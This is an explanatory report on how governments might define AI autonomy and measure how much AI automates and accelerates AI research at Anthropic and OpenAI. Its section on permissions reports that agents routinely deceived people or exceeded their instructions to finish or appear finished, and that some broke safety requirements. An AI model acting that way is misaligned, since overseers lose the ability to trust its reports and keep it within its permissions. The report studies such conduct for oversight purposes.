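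Another reason running time is the wrong thing to regulate is that developers can easily change it. Faster chips would shorten an agent's run without changing its ability. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill refers to systems that work autonomously for "long stretches", which, read literally, might cover a slow model but not a faster version of the same model.

Task length is a better starting point for a definition of autonomy, but the definition must also specify several other things, most importantly how much help people may give. If an engineer answers three questions and corrects one mistake during a 40-hour task, the AI has done most of the work, but not autonomously. METR's tests allow no such help. They also supply complete instructions, whereas in many jobs part of the work is deciding what to do.

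A definition should also say whether the system has to succeed consistently. ShellBench, a new test of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and bills, runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. One of Meta's models scored 56 percent with one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 38 percent with another, so a definition also has to name the tools and software that the system may use.

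An autonomous system must also stay within its permissions, which a success rate doesn't measure. An agent that completes a 40-hour task by using someone else's password has a long time horizon, but a ministry would not want it to work unsupervised. In about 10 percent of the ShellBench attempts that produced the right result, the agent broke at least one safety requirement. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished.

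Cost also affects whether people will leave an AI to work alone, since a person may be cheaper. METR has proposed measuring this with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. METR estimated expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models.

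A legislator could combine these requirements into an operational definition. For example, a system might count as autonomous at the 40-hour level if, given one written instruction, a named harness and a budget of $2,000, it completes at least 80 percent of a secret set of tasks that take skilled newcomers 40 hours each. A task would count as completed only if the system succeeded in all three of three runs, with no further help and without exceeding its permissions. These numbers are illustrative, and a security agency might set a much lower success rate.

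Timing people on such long tasks would be the main expense. With 50 tasks and three people per task, a government would need 6,000 hours of skilled work, or $900,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its trial. It would also have to pay for failed attempts and replace any tasks that leaked.

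## How much AI research is done by AI

METR's time horizons come from tests set by people outside the AI companies, but a government needs the companies' internal records to find out how much of their research AI does. The simplest figure the companies publish is the share of their code that AI writes.

### The share of code

AI was generating 50 percent of new code at Google by early 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), an Apollo Research paper by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, reports that Claude's share had passed 90 percent by November.

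This measure is already close to saturation. When Claude's share rises from 80 to 90 percent, the share that people write halves, from 20 to 10 percent. The next halving would add only five points to Claude's share, and the one after that two and a half. A chart of AI's share will therefore look almost flat from now on, even if the work is changing quickly.

AI's share of a company's code can rise even when people write as much code as before. If an engineer writes 1,000 lines a month, AI's share is 80 percent when it adds 4,000 lines and 90 percent when it adds 9,000. The share also depends on how a company labels code that a person and an AI system wrote together. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may need new software to keep track of this. Until companies use the same rules, nobody can safely compare Google's figure with Anthropic's.

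For a government, the main weakness of measuring AI's share of code is that it shows almost nothing about who chooses the research. If an engineer picked an idea, planned the experiment and had Claude write every line of the program, the AI share would be 100 percent, the same as if an agent had picked the idea itself. The figure also leaves out reviewing, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes as the new constraint on Anthropic's engineers.

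### Grading every task

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes listing all the tasks in AI research and grading how far AI has automated each one. The list would be modeled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Economists often use O\*NET to study automation, but its descriptions are too broad to measure the automation of AI research. For example, the first task listed under "Computer and Information Research Scientists" is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover most of what an AI company does.

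Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results and communicating them. The "running" category, for example, covers watching training runs for faults, keeping the chips working and keeping the service reliable for customers. Epoch AI split a task when AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It gave particular detail on tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage them.

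Each task gets a grade from 0 to 5, which Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5. The table applies the grades to an invented project in which a team wants to know whether removing near-duplicate programs from its training data makes a small language model better at coding.

| Level | What it means | Example from the project | Hours without AI | Hours people spend now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | A researcher chooses the question alone | 3 | 3 |
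| AL1, marginal | AI helps with look-ups, brainstorming or polishing, but the work stays the same | AI tidies the wording of the final report | 2 | 2 |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI suggests controls, and the researcher writes the plan | 7 | 5 |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI runs the statistics that the researcher asks for, one comparison at a time | 6 | 4 |
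| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI writes the filter and the training code from a one-paragraph request | 22 | 4 |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent watches the training run and restarts it after faults | 10 | 0 |

AI leads or works alone on two of the six tasks, or 33 percent. Without AI, those two tasks would have taken 32 of the project's 50 hours, or 64 percent. But they account for only 4 of the 18 hours that people now spend on the project, or 22 percent. A published share therefore means little unless the company explains how it weighted the work. Weighting by people's current hours is especially misleading because a task that AI takes over completely drops out of the total.

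The boundary between AL3 and AL4 depends on how general the request was and how closely someone supervised the work, so two people could easily grade the same work differently. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective and suggests that companies could develop better ones with internal benchmarks.

The list could also go out of date. AI systems may not need to write memos for one another, so a memo-writing task could stay at AL2 for years without slowing research. Epoch AI also accepts that future systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of today's tasks would miss the work that mattered.

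### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published a first set of results on this scale on 17 September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built its prototype R&D Automation Index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. They put the share of AI research that Claude "leads" (AL4) at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. In August, more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

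The 90 percent includes the 26 percent that Claude leads, as Campbell explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). That leaves at least 64 percent of the work at AL3, where people still make the decisions, and less than 10 percent at the lower levels. The typical piece of research at Anthropic in August was therefore a collaboration under close human direction. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a very different impression, reporting that the share Claude leads rose from "effectively nothing" at the start of the year.

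The share of work above a cut-off can rise very quickly without a sudden change in ability. If a lot of work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised much of it to AL4. The two values are also a poor basis for a forecast. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent in early 2028, while an exponential curve would have passed 100 percent by November 2026, which is impossible for a share.

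Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Even a modest bias could change the result substantially. Suppose the rater wrongly promoted 15 percent of AL3 work to AL4 and made no other mistakes. If 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, the true share at AL4 would be about 15 percent, and the other 11 points of the reported 26 percent would be errors.

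The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because a rater with that bias should have promoted plenty of work then too. But this holds only if February already had a lot of collaborative work and the same model rated both months in the same way. Anthropic could test this by having one rater grade records from both months, with the dates removed, and asking people to grade a sample of them.

The records may also overstate AI's share of the work, because an agent logs everything it does in detail, while a researcher can reject a bad idea without writing anything down. That kind of judgement is probably the hardest part of research to automate, and also the hardest to find in records such as Slack messages.

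The index may also apply AL5 more strictly than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI grades individual tasks, so an agent that looks after training runs without help could earn AL5 for that task alone. In Mint's account of the index, an AL5 system would find a problem, then plan, develop, test and deploy a solution without people. If Anthropic's models used that description, the absence of AL5 shows that no complete cycle of work was autonomous, though some individual tasks may have been.

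Anthropic plans to update its figures regularly and hopes that other laboratories will publish comparable ones. According to Ghaffary, it also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data similar to what employees have. That access could let them repeat the grading, which nobody can do from the published percentages.

### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is close to AL3 or AL4, depending on how much direction the system needs. OpenAI reported how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed, but it did not grade its work on the AL scale.

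The main measure of agent use is the *agent-workday*, eight hours of an agent running. Until June, agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked, but in mid-August the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues, citing a second OpenAI report, report that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November.

Use varied widely among researchers. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so some of the gap may reflect different jobs.

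Agent-workdays measure effort rather than results. An agent that works for eight hours without making progress counts as much as one that solves the problem in that time, and an agent that solves it in two hours counts for less. A single large project can also distort the ratio. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If all the agents ran the whole time, that comes to 110,000 agent-workdays. In an organisation of 1,000 researchers, who together work about 20,000 days a month, this project would add 5.5 to the monthly ratio.

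OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's categories of work. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in coding, technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text, but planning takes very few words. A decision to abandon one experiment and start another fits in a sentence, while the code for either may run to thousands of lines. The amount of text is therefore a poor measure of AI's influence on decisions and may well understate it.

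OpenAI's success rates are closer to what a government wants to know. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent completed it, leaving out cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates rose during 2026, but over the last six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. That intervention rate is compatible with AL4, which allows a supervisor to correct the work, so it doesn't show whether the agents were leading or collaborating.

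One of OpenAI's less ambitious measures is how often researchers ask colleagues for help, which doesn't depend on a machine's judgement. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main technical support channel, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This is good evidence that agents have replaced some of the help colleagues used to give, though only for one kind of work.

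### Can the two companies be compared?

The headline figures of Anthropic and OpenAI can't be compared because they measure different things. Anthropic's 26 percent is the share of work that meets a standard of autonomy, while OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent-workdays to each human workday measures running time. Expressing that ratio as a share, with agents putting in 85 percent of all working time, doesn't make the two comparable. OpenAI could have a higher ratio because its agents are more capable, because they are slower, or because its researchers start more of them and discard more of the results.

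Both companies report a rapid increase in AI's role during 2026, and neither claims that AI runs its research. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

A proper comparison of the two companies seems feasible, because Anthropic uses the grades from Epoch AI's proposal and OpenAI uses its categories of work. If both published a grade for every category, a government could see whether, for example, AI leads data preparation at one company and only assists with it at the other. The government would also need to check that the companies grade the same way, perhaps by giving both the same few hundred anonymised records and comparing the results.

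### Budgets, timesheets and surveys

Some other signs of automation don't require anyone to grade tasks. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups: experiments, surveys, records of daily operations and facts about the organisation. Several concern how well people oversee AI. The table covers the metrics most directly related to how much of the work AI does.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
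|---|---|---|
| Capital share (computing as a percentage of R&D spending) | AI is replacing paid staff | The share also rises when a company trains larger models or pays more for computing |
| Researchers' time | People are moving from writing code to directing and checking AI | Priorities change for other reasons, and software can't record thinking away from a screen |
| Use of computing | Agents inside the company are taking a larger share | Efficient agents need less computing, and customer demand affects the split |
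| Number of researchers | Fewer people can do the same work | Hiring also follows funding and changes of strategy |
| Staff surveys | Which tasks and teams benefit most from AI | Novelty inflates the answers, and people stop mentioning tasks they no longer do |
| AI's role in major decisions | AI is proposing or recommending what to train and release | Staff may play down AI's influence to protect their reputations |
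| Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | Whether people still improve the result | The answer depends on the tasks and on how expert the people are |

Capital share is one of the easiest of these to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts. Chan and colleagues define it as

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100.

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research, $1.5 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on everything else. Its capital share is 75 percent. If it then doubles its computing to train a larger model, the share rises to 86 percent, even though AI has not taken over any more of the work. A breakdown of how the company uses its computing would show that the increase went to training rather than to internal agents.

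Data on how researchers spend their time would probably be more useful to a government, but they are harder to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for instructing AI, reviewing its output and doing the research directly. A steady shift towards the first two would be strong evidence of automation. Staff may reasonably object to being watched this closely, and a detailed breakdown could reveal a company's research strategy to its competitors.

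The number of researchers is the measure most likely to mislead a labour ministry. While AI can do only part of the job, it may make each researcher more valuable, so a company could hire more researchers even as it automates more of their work. Headcount might not fall until AI can do nearly all of the job, which would be too late to serve as a warning.

Most of these measures share that problem, because they record automation that has already happened. They also come from the companies, which might understate their progress if they feared regulation. Chan and colleagues recommend having third parties run the surveys or check the results.

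They also want companies to compare the automation of safety research with that of other research. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing for all its AI research and about 12 percent of the computing for its AI-driven research. This suggests that the AI-driven research focused more on safety than Anthropic's research as a whole. But the figures cover only one week, and Anthropic notes that some safety research depends more on expert staff than on computing.

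### Tests of research skill

Outside tests can check whether AI is capable of the work that companies report handing over to it. The best results so far are on tasks with a known answer. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic. PaperBench is harder because the agent must replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, but in both tests someone else has already chosen the question and shown that it has an answer.

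Less evidence exists on how well AI chooses what to study. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This skill is useful to a company that has more ideas than computing power to test them. But picking the better of two ideas is much easier than coming up with one, and when models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful.

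Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and studied the benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that AI mainly helps researchers. It can't yet produce major advances in the core of model training on its own, although some researchers described "signs of life".

METR's conclusion is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work if most of that work is routine. METR's conclusion should carry more weight than the index on who does the important research, because METR is independent and looked at what the work contributed. METR also studied the separate question of how much this help speeds up AI progress.

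### What an average can hide

A company-wide average can hide a line of research that AI already runs almost alone. Suppose a laboratory has 20 lines of research of equal size. AI leads every task in one of them, from choosing the experiments to interpreting the results, and 22 percent of the work in the other 19. The average is about 26 percent (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 22). A second laboratory where AI leads 26 percent of the work in every line would report the same figure, even though people still do or closely direct most of the work in each of its lines.

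The first laboratory is the one a government would want to know about, especially if its automated line of research improves the training of the next model. Such a line may exist soon. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. They recommend that companies report how automated each category of task is and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A California state agency has recommended requiring similar reports.

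A high average can also be uninformative, because one remaining human task may limit the pace of research. If AI did 59 of 60 equally weighted tasks and people still had to choose the research direction, the automated share would be 98 percent, but the whole process might still be limited by how fast those people worked. Automating the last task would add less than two points to the share and could matter more than automating the other 59. Chan and colleagues warn about such bottlenecks and give high-level research direction as an example, citing *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 workshop report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

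A grade for autonomy also doesn't measure how much an agent can do with that autonomy, so Pistillo and colleagues would measure the resources agents can use without human approval. These are above all computing for experiments, but also access to training runs and to the tests a company uses to evaluate its models. Suppose two laboratories both let agents choose their next experiment. One caps each experiment at $500 of computing, while the other lets its agents use a tenth of the company's chips for a week. Both have the same automation level, but only agents at the second could pursue a major research programme before anyone approved it.

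## How much AI speeds up AI research

The *acceleration factor* is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI's help. At a factor of 2, developers make two years of progress in one, so a ministry that expected to have six years to prepare for some system would have three. An AI company can hand most of its research to AI without improving its models any faster, for instance if every experiment still has to wait for chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all put some version of this idea into their safety policies, and in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold.

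### From an entry-level researcher to a rate of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do about them. Its threshold for AI research has changed over time, according to Anthropic's published version history. From March 2025, the policy had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling roughly means the combined growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency.

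The entry-level test became hard to apply as models acquired some of a junior researcher's skills but not others. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out and that doing so relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, changing the threshold to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities.

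*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways of meeting the threshold in the current policy. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would take two at the baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

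OpenAI's threshold is much higher. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework reserves the top level for AI that can do superhuman research on its own, or that sustains for several months a pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to progress substantially faster than historical rates, without giving a number. A doubling of the pace of progress would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold, fall well short of OpenAI's top level, and might or might not meet Google DeepMind's threshold.

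A threshold based on the rate of progress can detect when many partial contributions from AI add up to faster research, which a test of whether AI can replace a researcher would miss. But an evaluator can test a single model against a job description, whereas measuring the rate of progress requires tracking a whole company's work over many months and comparing it with a baseline.

### The pace nobody observes

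The acceleration factor is hard to measure mainly because it compares the progress researchers made with AI to the progress they would have made without it, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's researchers, for example, worked with Claude throughout 2026.

The acceleration factor depends on how fast a company would progress without AI, which can't be determined from the observed pace alone. Suppose a company's models used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index and now gain 28. If they would still be gaining 14 without AI, the factor is 2. If extra staff and better data would have raised the pace to 20 anyway, the factor is 1.4. If the easy discoveries had run out and the pace would have fallen to 10, the factor is 2.8.

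Knowing exactly how much faster AI makes each task would not solve the problem, because some tasks may not speed up at all. Suppose 80 percent of the work runs ten times faster and the rest runs at its old speed. The work now takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so

overall speed-up = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6.

Even if AI did 80 percent of the work instantly, research would be only 5 times as fast overall. To make it 12 times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 92 percent of the work.

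Faster work by researchers also doesn't bring equally fast progress, because research needs computing as well as labour. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

progress = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3),

where "labour" includes work done by AI. If compute stays fixed, eight times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, since the cube root of 8 is 2. The exponent of 1/3 is an assumption, and a different one changes the result a lot. With an exponent of 1/2, four times the labour would be enough to double the pace.

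Combining the two calculations shows that if AI makes a laboratory's researchers 3.6 times as productive, as in the first example, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.5. Doubling productivity alone would raise the pace by only 26 percent, which is why Anthropic's clarification in April mattered.

### What researchers report

The easiest way to estimate how much AI speeds up research is to ask the people who use it. Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, so the most enthusiastic users may have been the most likely to answer.

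Survey respondents may also answer a different question from the one intended. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful the work is to the respondent's team or its leaders. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make 20 charts in an hour, each of which would take an hour by hand. Measured by speed, AI saved her 19 hours. But if she needed only two of the charts and would never have made the others, it saved her one hour. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI lets people do more valuable work.

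METR's 2025 trial with software developers is the best-known reason to distrust self-reports. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their task times by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut them by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), so the programmers had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80).

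Randomisation makes such a trial the most reliable of these methods for the people and tools it covers, but it doesn't measure the acceleration factor. The programmers worked on mature software with tools from early 2025, and nobody can randomly assign half of an AI company to work without AI for a year.

Repeating the trial was also hard. METR (2026) reported in February that the raw results of a follow-up gave some evidence of a speed-up, but only very weak evidence of its size. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure the time spent by programmers who ran several AI agents at once. People who depend heavily on AI also have reason to avoid a trial that may forbid it, and losing them would make AI look less useful than it is. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier,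 partly because participants said so.

The cube root in the formula reduces the effect of overestimated productivity. If staff really are 12 times as productive and compute is fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.3. If they overestimate by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in the trial did, they are really about 8 times as productive, and progress still doubles. Planners therefore have at least as much reason to worry about the exponent as about exaggeration by staff.

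### Eight times as much code

Counting output avoids relying on memory. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' total output, though he adds that others at METR disagree.

One version of the argument treats research output as the amount of code multiplied by the amount of all other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of researchers' time before AI. If AI increases the amount of code eightfold and other work stays the same, research output is about 2.8 times as high (8^(1/2)) if coding took half of researchers' time, and about 1.7 times as high (8^(1/4)) if it took a quarter.

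If code is useless without the ideas and analysis that go with it, that other work strictly limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Kwa's note tests this idea with a case in which every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and each used to take half the time. Even instant coding would then only double a researcher's output, and she would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either the limit is not that strict or much of the extra code adds little.

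The second possibility is hard to dismiss. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful now as before AI, but AI may use more lines to do the same job. If it uses twice as many, the real increase in code output is fourfold, and the gain in research falls from 2.8 to 2. Researchers may also test weaker ideas because code now takes less effort to write. A commenter on the note said that their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap among software developers, whose commits grew far more than their releases.

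Researchers' output can increase much more than the pace of progress. In the formula with fixed compute, 2.8 times the research labour makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. Code counts can therefore support the claim that Anthropic's researchers have more than doubled their output, but this would not show that the company has met its threshold.

### Trends in capability

Since Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of improvement, the most direct evidence is a graph of its models' capabilities over time. An analyst fits one line to the earlier models and another to the recent ones, then divides the second slope by the first. Unlike a survey, this measures the overall change in pace, which reflects anything that limits the value of faster coding.

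The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, so it also attributes to AI the effects of any other change, such as a growing staff or faster growth in compute. If AI was already helping during the baseline period, the method underestimates its effect, because the old pace already includes some of it. Developers can also make progress appear to accelerate by training more heavily for the kinds of tasks in the index.

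Changes also take time to show up in capability trends. A model finished in October reflects research from the preceding months, and it takes several more models to distinguish a new slope from one unusually good release. The best public score on Epoch AI's index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. On its own, that would suggest no recent acceleration, but Anthropic's unreleased models gave a different impression.

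### The February risk report and METR's objections

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey of staff who used the model, internal tests of research skill and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR reviewed the argument and published its criticism in May.

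METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown it. The survey was small, its questions were poorly framed and had too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

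METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so readers outside Anthropic had to take much of the argument on trust. METR had access to some of this evidence, partly through other work with Anthropic. It recommended a larger survey with better questions, and more indicators that could give early warning.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

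The public version of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the acceleration from AI at "less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, although it thought its models had been important in keeping the faster trends going.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under 2. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

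METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The dispute matters because the public wording suggested that the company was safely below the threshold, while the private analysis found that it had almost reached it.

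Anthropic was still reporting lower figures in September. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* mentions an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and a later estimate of about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Neither figure demonstrates a doubling, though "at least 1.5" does not rule one out.

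### What METR could see inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the most thorough outside study of the question so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

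METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output and spending on AI agents. It also saw internal surveys, documents on research that AI had done autonomously and forecasts for a future model. It interviewed about 15 important staff, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive.

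METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a real safety concern, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's interest in protecting its commercial secrets.

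METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. When METR made different but reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

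Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its acceleration an illusion, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the lower figure misleading. The result also depends on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and outsiders can't test. thezvi notes that, using only the public models, one can still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

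### From a faster pace to AI's contribution

The acceleration factor measures only the speedup caused by AI, so it can be below 2 even if the pace has doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. On that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so the acceleration factor is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the pace rose to 1.3, and 2.1 if it rose to 3. These factors are slightly too low if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025.

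Whether a factor of 1.7 meets Anthropic's threshold depends on the baseline. Zinner reports that the policy compares the current pace with both the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would now expect without such help. Suppose the first baseline is 1 and the second is 1.2, so that a factor of 1.7 brings the current pace to about 2. Progress has then doubled relative to the first baseline, with AI accounting for a substantial part of the increase, but it has not doubled relative to the second.

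METR found the surveys and interviews hard to interpret, but thought they were also consistent with a doubling due to AI. Several weak sources together are more convincing than any one of them, but these are not entirely independent, because enthusiasm at Anthropic might affect staff's answers in both surveys and interviews.

The assessment covers one company and well-specified tasks. The newest models may be improving much more slowly at tasks with no clear measure of success, such as deciding which research to pursue. In METR's later time-horizon results, models did worst on work that needed human judgement, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

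### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks, in the filings for its planned IPO. In its first prospectus, filed on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold at that point.

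On 10 November Anthropic filed another amendment, having decided that it now met the threshold. It reached this decision from its general pace of progress and from "what we expect from future models", not from anything its current models had demonstrated. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling before any model has demonstrated it.

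Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, had already concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected much less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Acting on expectations makes sense when the evidence arrives late, since a company that waits for a year of benchmark scores may be well into the next stage of acceleration before it responds. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR checked past scores. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models.

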